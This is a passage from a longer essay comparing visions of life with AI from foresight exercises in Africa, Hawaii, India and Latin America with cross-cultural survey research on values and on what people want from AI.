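Race, memory and extraction all bear on life after AGI. Extraction concerns who supplies the minerals, land and power for the machines and what they get in return. In *AI 2040*, the suppliers include Mongolians and Canadians. Memory matters because developers train AI on what people have recorded. A language model, or a machine like Talabi's electric mothers, would advise badly on behalf of any family whose history nobody had written down. Race matters because a scenario in which "people" receive a dividend must still specify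 which people receive it and how much each of them gets.

Some of these problems might disappear if superintelligent machines could mine asteroids, as Hassabis expects, because no one would need to mine cobalt in the Congo. But the Congolese would then lose the one thing the machines' owners had needed from them, and would have to rely on those owners' goodwill, as Wakanda's neighbours do. Forecasters who predict asteroid mining therefore also need to explain what would happen to the Congolese.

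## Foresight exercises in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Indigenous communities

Participatory foresight collects visions of the future from people who, unlike novelists and artists, would probably never have written one down. An organizer leads a group, often of farmers, nurses, students or activists, through exercises and helps them turn their ideas into scenarios or stories. The method avoids some of the selection effects of prizes and publishing, but it gives the organizer a lot of influence over what people imagine.

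Many of these exercises have nothing to do with AI. *Futures Thinking Strategic Foresight in Action* (UN Futures Lab and ISC, 2025), a casebook on the Global South, includes disaster planning with ancestral knowledge in Bolivia, industrial strategy in Kyrgyzstan and at least four projects about food or farming. It also covers African Digital Futures, a 2021 project on data and technology. The project's organizers described nearly every step, so it is a good example of how a foresight exercise works.

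### From recruitment to finished story

*African Digital Futures*, from the Next Generation Foresight Practitioners (NGFP) network, presents eleven stories by young Africans, most of whom wrote in pairs. The network belongs to the School of International Futures, a British non-profit. According to Black History Month's *Disrupting Digital Futures in Africa* (2021), Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, funded the stories.

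The organizers of the foresight exercise described in NGFP's *Why explore the future of African Digital Societies* recruited 22 people aged 18 to 38, half men and half women. Eight formed a Kenyan team, eight a Nigerian team and six a pan-African team. The organizers say they looked for people whom debates about technology usually leave out, such as farmers, health workers and lawyers, and added a few software developers to explain unfamiliar terms. But they recruited from their own network of "next-generation changemakers", which probably includes few people who are happy with things as they are.

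The project was originally about data governance, the rules on who may collect and use data. The organizers thought technologists dominated that debate, so they asked participants to imagine a healthy digital society as a garden and to say which technologies people should plant and water, and which they should remove as invasive species. The new question was friendlier, but it also hinted that people should remove foreign technology, because invasive species come from elsewhere and so does most of Africa's digital technology.

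NGFP's *How we imagined the future of African digital societies* describes how participants began their group work with the "200-year present", Elise Boulding's idea that everyone shares the present with people born a century ago and people who will be alive a century from now. They then used a "futures triangle" to list what pulls a society towards a future, what pushes it there now and what from the past holds it back.

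Impact wheels came next. A group takes a change, such as the shift to remote work, and imagines it complete in 30 years, with most professionals working from home. They write down the direct consequences, then the consequences of those, then a third round. For example, fewer commuters could lead to fewer buses, which could leave cleaners unable to get to work. In the Manoa Method, participants build scenarios from the later rounds. Wendy Schultz, who developed it, wanted scenarios that differ as much as possible from the present, so participants keep even the ideas that seem absurd.

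In the last exercise, causal layered analysis, participants looked for the systems, beliefs and myths underlying a familiar problem. The organizers' example was the habit of choosing old men as leaders in Africa, where the median age is 19.7 and the average age of presidents is 62.

Between exercises, the teams heard from invited experts. Tanja Hichert, a foresight practitioner, told them that hopeful stories can help bring about better futures. Two speakers from the Orature Collective talked about storytelling, and participants discussed how colonialism and school curricula had cut Africans off from their culture. One of the project's six final priorities was that technology should offer a "way back", by working with African languages and traditions. The result doesn't show whether participants already believed this before they arrived.

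Turning eleven stories into six priorities also meant choosing what to leave out. NGFP put the stories online, so readers can compare them with the priorities.

The table applies the four questions to this project and three others.

| Exercise | Who made it, and who paid | Whose good life | Plenty and its owner | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Digital Futures, 2021 | 22 young Africans; Omidyar Network | Communities and the natural world around them | Data, which people own together | Citizens, through direct democracy |
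| African Futures and Innovation scenarios, revised in 2026 | Researchers at a South African institute | Africans in general, in terms of income and poverty | Economic growth; companies own the AI | The United States and China |
| Indigenous Protocol and AI, 2019–2020 | 35 invited participants; mainly CIFAR, a Canadian research institute | A community, its land and perhaps its machines | Knowledge, language and healthy land, under the community's control | Each community, by its own customs |
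| Human in the Loop, 2025 | Experts, members of the public and artists in India; Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies | Ordinary people whose lives AI affects | Better health care and farming; no owner specified | Designers and policymakers, whom the stories aim to persuade |

### Data as common property

The three African teams had similar concerns but ranked them differently. According to NGFP's *Project and Insights*, the Kenyans concentrated on climate change and the environment, the Nigerians on direct democracy, and the pan-African team on technology's effects on people's emotions and social lives. All three had the same prompt and method, so local conditions probably explain some of the difference, though in teams this small, one or two forceful people could also explain it.

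One priority the participants shared was treating data as a collective resource for the public good. They wanted rules that respond to local culture and allow cooperative ownership, whereas the European Union's data protection law mainly gives rights to individuals. For instance, farmers whose phones record rainfall and harvests could decide together whether to sell the records to a seed company. In *AI for the People*, a prize-winner in the Future of Life Institute's contest, people instead sell their data individually. Another shared priority was a "bio-internet", which would connect data to the natural world so that technology adds to nature rather than just extracting from it.

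None of the company leaders' essays starts from collective ownership, yet Omidyar Network, which paid for this project, gets its money from a Silicon Valley fortune. A funder's background evidently does not determine what participants will say. But Omidyar Network has also supported critics of the largest technology companies, so it may not have been disappointed by these conclusions.

Collective ownership meant more than state ownership. NGFP reports that Africans who mistrust their governments boycott official technology or find ways around it, and suspects that Ethiopia wanted its own social media platforms mainly to make censorship easier. The participants hoped data could be used to hold governments to account instead of to watch citizens. They would still need an institution that could hold everyone's data without abusing it, and cooperatives can also be corrupt.

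### A South African forecast with a Californian source

The African Futures and Innovation programme, part of South Africa's Institute for Security Studies, relies on forecasts by its own researchers and is not participatory in the same sense. It compares four scenarios up to 2050: Sustainable World, Divided World, Growth World and World@War. In *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, written during a 2026 update, the programme acknowledges that the scenarios underestimated AI's progress.

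The World@War scenario needed the most attention. In it, conflicts spread from the Middle East or elsewhere, and Africa's income per person stagnates or falls. By 2050 China's economy is 60% larger than America's, compared with 22% larger in the business-as-usual forecast. The programme had not properly considered AI systems beyond human control, but it now takes seriously a forecast, described by a group of experts as their "best guess", that AI could start improving itself in 2027. The description fits *AI 2027*, so a scenario from Berkeley seems to be shaping how forecasters in South Africa think about 2050.

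Their proposals also resemble those in *AI 2040*. ISS African Futures welcomes the near-parity between American and Chinese AI because it expects neither country to accept common rules while far behind the other. The precedent is nuclear weapons. Only the United States has used them in war, when no other country had them, and it eventually negotiated limits with the Soviet Union after the Soviets caught up. Africa's role in AI negotiations is mostly to hope that they succeed, since its development depends on a stable world.

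The programme also proposes ending the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because the owner of a closed model can switch it off. (It misleadingly gives OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, as an example of openness.) A terrorist group with its own powerful model would be a serious danger, but for most African users, the owner able to switch off a closed model would be in another country. According to the same article, the American government temporarily blocked exports of Anthropic's Mythos model. A hospital in Lusaka that relied on such a model could lose it overnight, while an open model on the hospital's own computers would keep running.

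These researchers considered AGI directly and reached a view close to Washington's. Anyone considering the topic may be drawn to that view. Their profession probably matters too, since people who study wars and alliances tend to start with the most powerful states. ISS African Futures collects other kinds of vision separately, and for its 2025 conference it published a booklet of young Africans' stories about 2050.

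### Machines as relatives

Two workshops in Honolulu in 2019 led to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020). The organizers invited people who already worked with both Indigenous culture and digital technology. The 35 who accepted included Hawaiians, Māori, Aboriginal Australians, Samoans, Cree, Lakota and Basques, along with a few non-Indigenous collaborators. Most of the money came from CIFAR, which had also supported early research on deep learning.

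Participants worried that outsiders might misuse traditional knowledge, so they kept unusually tight control over the result. The recordings stayed private, and participants agreed to review the paper before publication. They also said that there is no single Indigenous perspective and that none of them spoke even for their own communities.

In one exercise, participants pictured a gathering of their community 50 to 100 years from now, and an object or being through which people would deal with AI. They decided what it was made of and how it connected to the community's past and present. The prompt presupposed that people would still live in communities, gather and care about their ancestors, so the communal answers are unsurprising. It also presupposed that they would want AI. If the organizers had asked about an ordinary morning alone, the same people might have described something more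 private.

"Protocol" here means customary rules for starting and maintaining relationships, including relationships with animals, rocks and wind. The group asked whether these relationships should include AI, and on what terms. One suggestion was to treat it as a *skabe*, the Anishinaabe word for an unobtrusive but respected helper at a ceremony. The group contrasted this helper with the slaves of *Blade Runner* and the tyrant of *The Terminator*. Treating AI as kin also gives people obligations to it, and one contributor, Ashley Cordes, considered what an AI might need from them.

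In "Quartet", Jason Edward Lewis imagined young Hawaiians growing up with three AIs. One is modelled on Hawaiian ideas of land and family, another on the Blackfoot language, which describes the world more as flow than as objects, and the third on the octopus, whose arms can act partly on their own. The human and the three AIs make decisions together. Neither Zuckerberg's personal agents nor the handover of weapons in *AI 2040* involves such shared decisions.

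The group most sharply criticized codes of AI ethics that make human well-being the goal. Many Indigenous traditions do not place humans above the rest of creation, and the people who write these codes seldom consider that view. Under the paper's guidelines, developers should also take responsibility for hardware from the extraction of its materials to their return to the earth. The group also calls for a "fundamental review" of ownership and property, which it regards as products of non-Indigenous law. A plan to divide the galaxies into tradable claims depends on the ideas of property that the group wants reviewed.

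Treating a machine as a relative could be risky if somebody else owns it, because a company could profit from selling an assistant that customers feel obliged to look after. The group partly addressed this by asking communities to control the hardware and software they use. A workshop participant also worried that elders might end up talking only to machines.

A relational vision can also be coercive. In "Dreams of Kuanoʻo", Michael Running Wolf imagines a Hawaii that has regained its independence and requires every visitor to use an AI guide. The state uses the guide to teach visitors Hawaiian history, penalize the use of other languages in most public places and score how respectfully people behave. Many Hawaiians might sympathize with the aim after a century of pressure on their language, though visitors from Silicon Valley would probably consider it surveillance.

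### Worries on request in India

Human in the Loop was a project by Quicksand, a design studio, and Digital Futures Lab, a research group in Goa. Digital Futures Lab dates it to October 2025. The funder, Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies, draws on a fortune from the Indian software company Infosys.

Quicksand's *Human in the Loop* lists the four steps of a foresight exercise. The team scanned news and research for emerging uses of generative AI, then held a workshop where technologists and policy experts mapped possible consequences. Next, the team invited the public to submit stories about their hopes and concerns. Finally, artists and storytellers combined the experts' scenarios with the public's submissions. The subjects included health care, farming and the environmental harm caused by AI.

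Experts mapped the consequences first, then the public submitted stories, and artists contributed last. Quicksand does not say how many people responded or how the team chose among their stories, so the published collection cannot show what Indians in general expect. The organizers also described the project as an exploration of "unintended consequences", which may have discouraged people from submitting cheerful stories, though they could have done so.

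*Learning to speak to an elephant and other stories* describes another Indian project, whose organizers worked with rural communities in Karnataka and set out to accentuate "the positives". They asked how AI, local wireless networks and voice-based internet could improve things that villagers already did well. The previous project collected warnings and this one collected hopes because that was what each set out to find.

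Visions from outside the West are not necessarily less individualistic, as a smaller meeting in Goa suggests. On 9 April 2026 Digital Futures Lab, with support from the American MacArthur Foundation, brought 20 civil society leaders there to imagine a fair future with AI. One of them was Nidhi Goyal, who runs the disability organization Rising Flame. Rising Flame's *Imagining AI Futures for the Public Good* reports her as saying that AI tools give many disabled people new independence, and that robots might later add to it. She also pointed out that people who depend on human help already have little privacy, so the risks of data collection can feel remote to them.

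A machine that describes a letter may be better than a kind neighbour for someone who needs help reading it. People outside California can want this too. Okorafor's character Zelu, who wants to make decisions about her own body, would agree with Goyal.

### Rights and scenarios in Latin America

Latin American organizers have mostly worked with experts and activists. For the Latin American AI Index, Indice Latam (2023) convened focus groups on education, health, democracy, climate and biodiversity, automation, and academic research. Each group discussed an optimistic and a pessimistic future, what would lead to each, and Latin America's place in the world of AI. The organizers chose the six subjects by consulting people in government, business, universities and international bodies. Street vendors or domestic workers might have chosen other subjects, such as housing.

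*Inteligencia artificial, derechos humanos y justicia social* (Mendes, 2024) reports on a workshop by the digital rights organization Derechos Digitales about building futures "from Latin America". Its title links AI with human rights and social justice. Those are reasonable priorities for a rights organization, so the emphasis may reflect the organizer's mission more than Latin American culture.

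### How far Hollywood's robots have travelled

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers at Cambridge organized workshops around the world on how people imagine intelligent machines. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Global AI Narratives*, they planned ten workshops and invited writers, artists, philosophers, anthropologists and AI researchers. The Templeton World Charity Foundation and the ethics unit of DeepMind, an AI company, funded the project.

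The idea came from an earlier survey in Britain. Kanta Dihal, who led the project, said in Research Comms Podcast's *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal* that the survey had found *The Terminator*, *A.I.* and *I, Robot* influenced the British public most. She argued that American films spread along with American technology and clash with older local ideas about thinking machines.

The Cairo workshop in October 2019 provides the most detailed evidence. In *Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines*, Dihal, Hollanek and colleagues (2021) found that imported series and films such as *Star Trek* and *The Terminator* overshadowed local productions, which had much smaller budgets. Japanese cartoons were also popular and usually showed robots as friends. The Egyptian television series *Al Nihaya* borrows from *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*, including their robots, but does not adopt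 Hollywood's politics. It is set in Jerusalem in 2120, after the United States has broken apart and Arab states have captured the city.

Western influence went beyond films. Dihal and colleagues reported that rich Gulf states hired Western designers for their showpiece projects and advertised these projects to English speakers. The researchers expected more distinctive ideas from start-ups and online communities in countries such as Egypt and Tunisia, where governments had less to spend.

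Workshop participants talked mainly about inequality and hardly mentioned religion, although 93% of people in the region are Muslim. The only explicit mention of Islam was a question about whether a driverless car could comply with Sharia, which nobody answered. This should caution anyone who expects a "Muslim vision" of AI, but the participants were invited experts meeting at a university's business school. A meeting at a mosque in Upper Egypt could easily have produced a different discussion.

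The project led to *Imagining AI* (2023), a 25-chapter book edited by Cave and Dihal. Six chapters cover Europe, seven cover East and South East Asia, and four together cover Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. Subjects include Soviet robots, Chilean novels and South Korean policy, and Lewis and Noelani Arista, both from the Honolulu workshops, each wrote a chapter. According to Imperial College London's summary for a talk by Dihal, people almost everywhere imagine AI with a body but disagree about its proper place in society.

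Neither the book's summary nor the Cairo report measures how much of people's picture of AI comes from Hollywood. Hollywood's robots are almost certainly familiar across much of the world, but it is less clear whether they change what people want. Dihal told the Research Comms Podcast that Japan's friendly fictional robots help to explain its warmer attitude to real ones. She also mentioned the country's ageing population and need for carers, and either the fiction or this need could be the main cause.

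### Eight pictures of Africa

Policy documents also contain visions of the future, and those in African documents conflict. *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026), an essay by Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke in Africa Is a Country, identifies eight competing ways of describing AI in Africa. Each draws attention to some people and problems and away from others.

| Frame | How it presents Africa | Example | What it tends to miss |
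|---|---|---|---|
| African renaissance | Ready to leapfrog older stages of industrial growth | The African Union's AI strategy | Debt, dependence and unequal ownership |
| Vulnerability | Exposed to surveillance and bias | A report on surveillance by CIVICUS, a civil society alliance | Africans as makers of technology |
| Anti-colonial | A source of data, minerals and labour for others | Writing on "algorithmic colonization" | Differences within Africa, and its power to negotiate |
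| Sovereignty | States that should control their own systems | South Africa's data and cloud policy | Reliance on foreign suppliers; states that do not serve their citizens |
| Ubuntu | A source of ethics based on community | Work on relational AI ethics | Who owns the machines and the capital |
| Linguistic justice | Home to languages that AI serves badly | Lelapa and Masakhane, which work on African languages | Foreign control of systems that speak those languages |
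| Market pragmatism | A large market that needs common rules | The continental free-trade area's digital protocol | Workers, ownership and democratic control |
| Frugal innovation | Inventive with cheap devices and poor connections | Lelapa's small language model, InkubaLM | The need for public investment |

Western critics looking for an African alternative to Silicon Valley often choose Ubuntu, the idea that people become who they are through others. Nyamnjoh and Timcke describe it as only one of several competing views. The leapfrogging frame is much closer than Ubuntu to Amodei's dream of 20% growth, and market pragmatists want predictable rules, as Silicon Valley investors would. The anti-colonial frame is closer to the views of the young participants in African Digital Futures, who opposed purely extractive technology.

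Frames can also support each other. A government may borrow the language of colonial exploitation to argue for national control of data, then use that control to watch its opponents. Nyamnjoh and Timcke similarly warn that praise for ingenuity can make scarcity look like an authentic part of African life, when it is a political problem that needs fixing. Their essay analyses examples and does not count documents, so it cannot show which frame is most common or best funded.

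### A different vision or a different question

Of the four exercises in the first table, only the South African forecasts deal directly with AI that improves itself and surpasses people at most intellectual work. The Honolulu group thought about machines with needs and perhaps rights. It did not describe an economy that no longer needs human labour, although the linguist Hēmi Whaanga opened an essay in the paper by predicting one. African Digital Futures was about data, and its teams met 20 months before ChatGPT appeared. Human in the Loop was about the near-term effects of generative AI.

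Nobody asked most participants what they wanted after AGI, so these exercises should not be read as a rival to *AI 2040*. Participants also had good reasons to discuss other things, since people without reliable internet access have more urgent concerns than who will own galaxies. Chinasa Okolo, writing for the Social Science Research Council in April 2026, described African shortages of computing power, investment and internet access.

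People outside Silicon Valley and the West can imagine quite familiar futures with AGI. The South African forecasters envisaged a bargain between the United States and China, and the Nairobi team in the Future of Life Institute's contest imagined nations that individuals can join and leave. But these were security researchers and people with links to start-ups or international aid, who had more in common with the Californian authors than most of their neighbours do.

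The Honolulu workshops are better evidence of a different vision. Participants considered a future as distant as those in most AGI scenarios and questioned whether human interests should take priority and whether property is the right way to share things. The prompt encouraged communal answers, but reconsidering property was not part of it.

Some of the answers about nearer concerns would also matter after AGI. In *AI 2040*, the American government's payments to foreigners are a kind of gift. If data is a collective resource, as the young Africans argued, at least part of that money is payment for something the recipients helped to produce, and Congress has less right to set the amount alone. The share that any one village could claim for its data might be very small, but its residents would be in a stronger position if they were owed the money than if they received it as charity.

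The exercises differ in subject matter mostly because they asked different questions, but their disagreement about property looks like a real difference in vision. Organizers could test this with tools they already have, by giving farmers in Karnataka and programmers in Palo Alto an impact wheel with "machines can do every job" in the middle and comparing what each group writes around the edge.

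## Experiments and surveys on whether background changes the future people describe

Giving farmers and programmers the same impact wheel would be a small experiment. Researchers have made similar comparisons on related subjects, some by asking different groups identical questions and others by counting the same features in thousands of texts. Background might affect what people want from AI, what they value in general, or what they write, and a difference in one doesn't imply a difference in the others.

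### Control over AI or connection with it

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people. The team included Hazel Markus and Jeanne Tsai, two of the psychologists who drew up the American and East Asian lists of cultural defaults. People with an "independent" model of the self see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, while people with an "interdependent" model see themselves as connected to other people and things, and adjust to them. Earlier research had found the independent model more common among European Americans and the interdependent model more common in China, with African Americans drawing on both.

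A pilot study with 373 people tested this assumption. Each person chose one of seven pictures in which arrows of different sizes showed how much a person and the environment ideally influence each other. On a scale where 1 meant the environment strongly influences the person and 7 meant the reverse, European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62. The difference between the two American groups was not statistically significant, and the highest and lowest averages were less than one point apart.

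The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese participants. Each read about one of six future AI systems, which included systems for running a home, improving a team's meetings and monitoring endangered animals. They rated how important it was for people to control the system and to feel connected to it. They then chose the description closer to their ideal AI from each of nine pairs. One description in each pair gave the AI more "capacities to influence", such as emotions, a body or the freedom to act spontaneously.

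| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling the AI, from 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of feeling connected to it, from 1 to 5 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Ideal AI has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Ideal AI has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Ideal AI needs care from people as well as giving it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| Ideal AI deals with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

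Group membership explained 5% of the variation in answers about control, 17% for connection and 33% for the nine choices combined. Chinese participants rated control well above the midpoint of the scale and almost as highly as connection, so it would be misleading to say that Americans want control and Chinese people want connection. The groups disagreed much more about whether they wanted a relationship with the machine as well as control, and whether it should have something like a life of its own.

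The samples were small and differed in other ways. The Chinese participants were 70% male and averaged 32 years old, while the European Americans were 46% male and averaged 40. The differences between the groups remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. A third of the Chinese recruits failed the attention checks, compared with about a tenth of the European Americans, but including those who failed did not change the results. The format may have exaggerated some preferences, since participants had to pick an answer even to questions they had never considered, such as whether a wildlife monitor should have feelings. The team also chose groups that earlier studies had found to differ widely, so three countries picked at random would probably differ less.

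Zuckerberg's personal agent, which works around the clock for its owner and needs nothing in return, is close to the European American ideal. The Honolulu group's idea of AI as kin, with needs that people should consider, is closer to the Chinese one. African Americans rated connection half a point higher than European Americans did, although both groups live in the same country and can buy the same products. "American" may therefore be too broad a label for what a mostly white community of AI writers wants from machines.

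Handover, which *AI 2040* and many of Teslo's acquaintances accept in some form, does not fit this pattern. Only a fifth of the European Americans wanted even a household or factory system to deal with people on its own terms, so on this point some of the Bay Area's visions are further from ordinary American preferences than the Chinese answers are. But a person can accept the argument for handover without liking the kind of machine it involves.

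### What people want AI to leave alone

A larger survey, reported in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), covers more countries but a narrower subject. Between September 2024 and January 2025, the researchers, who work at Google, questioned 5,629 adults in 13 countries about what they regard as their culture and how AI that produces text and images should represent it.

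Respondents picked the three aspects of identity that mattered most when they thought about culture. Religion or tradition was the most common choice overall, picked by 48%. Excluding Cameroon, where only 56 people took part, the share ranged from 32% in Italy and South Korea to 68% in Indonesia. It was 40% in the United States. The near absence of religion from the Californian visions is therefore unusual in America as well as abroad, and matches their largely secular readership more closely than the American public.

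Family was among the top three for 48% of Americans, the highest figure in any country, and for only 18% of Japanese and Indonesian respondents. This does not match the usual contrast between an individualistic West and a family-centred East. The low Indonesian figure does not show that Indonesians care less about their relatives, because respondents had only three choices and 74% of Indonesians used one on ethnicity or tribe. Whether the usual contrast appears depends heavily on the question.

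Van Liemt and colleagues also asked whether any aspect of people's culture should never appear in generative AI tools.

| Country | Yes, some things should never appear | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon (56 people) | 43% | 34% | 23% |
| Italy | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| India | 39% | 39% | 21% |
| Indonesia | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| Japan | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Germany | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| France | 29% | 37% | 34% |
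| Brazil | 28% | 40% | 32% |

People in every country mentioned religion, including sacred texts, symbols and rituals. Some Americans mentioned slavery and some Germans mentioned Hitler, because they did not trust AI to handle painful history. One German respondent wanted no pictures of people because fakes kept appearing.

Most visions of the future leave out this kind of refusal. Amodei's "opt-out problem" concerns people who turn down useful technology and fall behind. But someone might gladly accept an AI doctor and still want no machine to write a prayer or depict an ancestor. An author who asked what people want to keep for themselves could allow for that without giving up any of the medical benefits.

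#### Whether publics outside the West are more cautious

Barkett may well be right that publics in the Global South are more cautious about AI than its developers, but this would not distinguish them from the American public, which Pew found to be far less hopeful than American AI experts. Neither of these surveys clearly supports the stronger claim that people outside the West are more cautious than people in it. More Indians than Germans wanted to keep something out of AI, but Italians were even more likely to want this, and Brazilians were the least likely. Ge and colleagues' Chinese participants were much more willing than either American group to accept AI with autonomy.

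Neither survey measured how worried people were about losing their jobs or about AI in general, so people from different backgrounds could still differ on those subjects. Someone can also want an expressive household robot but distrust the company that sells it.

Unfamiliarity does not explain much either. In van Liemt and colleagues' survey, 48% of respondents in both India and Nigeria described themselves as quite familiar with generative AI, compared with 24% in the United States, 17% in France and 9% in Japan. The figures for India and Nigeria are probably too high, because the survey was in English there and every Nigerian respondent was under 35. The researchers weighted the results to match each country's population, but weighting cannot make up for the lack of older Nigerians in the sample.

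### How far values differ between countries

People's wishes for AI may depend on more general values, which psychologists have measured in far larger samples. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used data from three different questionnaires. One was given to 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and the others to representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. On average, a person's country accounted for only 2–12% of the differences in values between individuals. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that people in different countries agree about values more than they disagree, and rejected the strong claim that culture determines values.

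An earlier study, *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001), had found that people in most countries also rank values in much the same order. Benevolence (caring for people close to oneself), universalism (concern for everyone and for nature) and self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) were consistently near the top. Power, tradition and stimulation were near the bottom. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or higher with the worldwide ranking.

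If people almost everywhere rank self-direction highly, a future in which they choose their own projects would appeal far beyond Silicon Valley. That weakens the case of critics who treat individual freedom as a sign that a vision was written by Californians. Making a start-up the typical project still reflects Silicon Valley's habits.

The low rank of tradition does not necessarily conflict with the Google survey, in which religion or tradition was the most common answer, because the questions were different. A woman in Jakarta might say that religious festivals define her culture but not treat tradition as her main guide when choosing a career.

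#### What a share of 10% means

Suppose that 10% of the variance in some value lies between countries, and that country averages and individuals within a country both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the total variance is 1, the standard deviation is √0.1, or about 0.32, for country averages and √0.9, or about 0.95, for individuals within a country.

The average gap between two random draws from a normal distribution is 2/√π, or about 1.13, times its standard deviation. This gives three results, all in units of the overall standard deviation:

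- The averages of two countries differ by about 0.36.
- Two people from the same country differ by about 1.07.
- Two people from different countries differ by about 1.13.

Choosing a second author from another country rather than the first author's own therefore increases the expected difference in this value by only about 5%. An editor who wants a wider range of values would do better to ask candidates what they value, or to look for differences in faith, politics and occupation.

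How much nationality matters also depends on the subject. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, examined 243 questions from the World Values Survey, mainly using the answers of 87,882 people in 59 countries. They asked independent judges to sort many of the questions by subject. The table gives the share of variation that lies between countries for six of those subjects, and a figure for personality from *Personality traits across countries*. The last column applies the calculation above to each share, so it is approximate.

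| Subject | Share of variation between countries | Extra difference between two people if they come from different countries |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 1.8% | 1% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 5% |
| Economy | 13% | 7% |
| Corruption | 17% | 10% |
| Migration | 17% | 10% |
| Religion | 26% | 16% |
| Sexuality | 31% | 20% |

Even for sexuality, most of the variation was within countries. The importance of family hardly differed between countries, although people who agree that family matters may still disagree about who should cook.

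These figures suggest that a more international set of authors would change some parts of visions of the future more than others. Nationality is a fairly poor guide to people's views on economic questions, including ownership. It is a better guide to their views on religion and sexuality, which most of the influential texts barely discuss. Amodei's "biological freedom" includes control over reproduction, a subject on which countries disagree unusually strongly. Authors from Cairo or Manila might challenge that passage more readily than they would challenge private ownership of data centres.

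The young Africans and the Honolulu group questioned private ownership, but people with similar interests in Oakland would also include critics of private property. These groups are therefore weak evidence about how whole nations differ.

#### Where small differences add up

Nationality matters more than a share of 10% implies, for three reasons. The first is that people who write manifestos are rarely average. If two countries' averages lie 0.36 standard deviations apart, at equal distances on either side of the world average, about 2.7% of people in one country and 1.1% in the other would be more than two standard deviations above the world average. A small difference between ordinary citizens therefore becomes a ratio of about two and a half to one among the most committed, who are the most likely to write a book about the future.

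Small differences can also add up. With a gap of 0.36 on a single value, someone guessing which of two countries a person came from would be right about 57% of the time. With 25 unrelated values that all differed by the same amount, the guesser would be right about 83% of the time. Real values overlap, so the improvement would be smaller, but the combined features of an imagined society may still make it recognizably American even if no single feature does.

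*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) found that countries had moved further apart in their values on tolerance and self-expression, especially rich Western countries from the rest of the world. Disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend. Differences between countries therefore probably account for a larger share of the variation in those values now than in Fischer and Schwartz's older data.

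### Customs and institutions

Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural differences in a global “survey of world views”*, put questions from nearly 50 measures to 8,883 people, almost all of them students, in 33 countries that hold about two thirds of the world's population. The largest differences between countries were in religion, everyday behaviour that follows local norms, family roles and living arrangements, and ethnic nationalism. Differences were smaller in the values that cross-cultural psychologists usually study.

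The researchers chose students partly to keep levels of education similar. Students from different countries may resemble each other more than their compatriots do, which would make the study understate differences between countries. Students are still a reasonable comparison for studying who writes about AI, because nearly everyone who publishes a scenario about superintelligence has been to university, and foreign writers of such scenarios would probably be graduates too.

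Fischer and Schwartz's results are consistent with this. To them, only conformity values, such as obeying rules and not upsetting others, seemed good candidates for measuring a shared national culture. Conformity is a personal value about following social norms, and people learn how much to conform by seeing what happens to those who conform too little.

Institutions can differ even when norms and values are alike. A nurse in Oslo and a nurse in Houston may care equally about looking after old people, but one works in a tax-funded system and the other deals with insurers every day. If someone asked them to design care for 2045, the first might put AI doctors in public clinics, while the second might give every patient an AI to argue with the insurance company. Each would be taking their own payment system for granted rather than revealing an unusual value.

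This distinction matters for the causal claim because an author can absorb a cultural default without holding any distinctive belief. The small differences in values between countries count against the idea that Californians imagine different futures because they want different things. But they are compatible with Californians wanting much the same things as everyone else and picturing familiar ways of providing them. The cash dividend in *AI 2040* is an example, since an American who proposes a cheque and a Briton who proposes a free service may both want people to be secure.

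The second version is also easier to address. A foreign reader of a draft can point out in an afternoon that another country runs its hospitals or railways differently, whereas persuading an author to hold different values may take years, if it is possible or desirable at all.

### Men's novels and women's novels

Questionnaires cannot show whether an author's background affects what they write. Literary scholars have better evidence, because they have far more books to count. In *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018) studied 104,000 works of fiction, most of them dated between 1780 and 2007. They used software to find the named characters in each book and collect the words attached to them, including verbs for a character's actions, adjectives describing the character and nouns for the character's possessions. They then calculated how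 many of those words described women.

On average, women received between a quarter and a third of the description in books by men, and a share much closer to half in books by women. The gap hardly changed in two hundred years, although authors described men and women in steadily more similar language.

Women wrote about half of all fiction titles in 1850 and about a quarter in 1950. Underwood and colleagues describe two plausible reasons for the decline: men took up novel-writing as it gained prestige, and other careers opened to women. Female characters also took up less space in fiction over roughly the same period.

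The change in authors could account for some of that loss. As a rough calculation, suppose women receive 30% of the description in men's books and 48% in women's, and all books are the same length. If women's share of authors falls from a half to a quarter, fictional women's share of the description falls from 39% to 34.5%, which is a noticeable but moderate drop. Fictional women also became less prominent in books by women, so there was another cause. The researchers suggest that literary ideals may have changed, or that adventure stories, detective novels and westerns displaced domestic fiction.

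When the software labelled a character as a woman, it was right about 95% of the time, but it missed about one woman in six. The study also left out first-person narrators, and the university libraries that supplied most of the books hold too few pulp magazines. The researchers found broadly the same decline in women characters in a second collection of novels, and the same decline in women authors in samples from the trade magazine Publishers Weekly.

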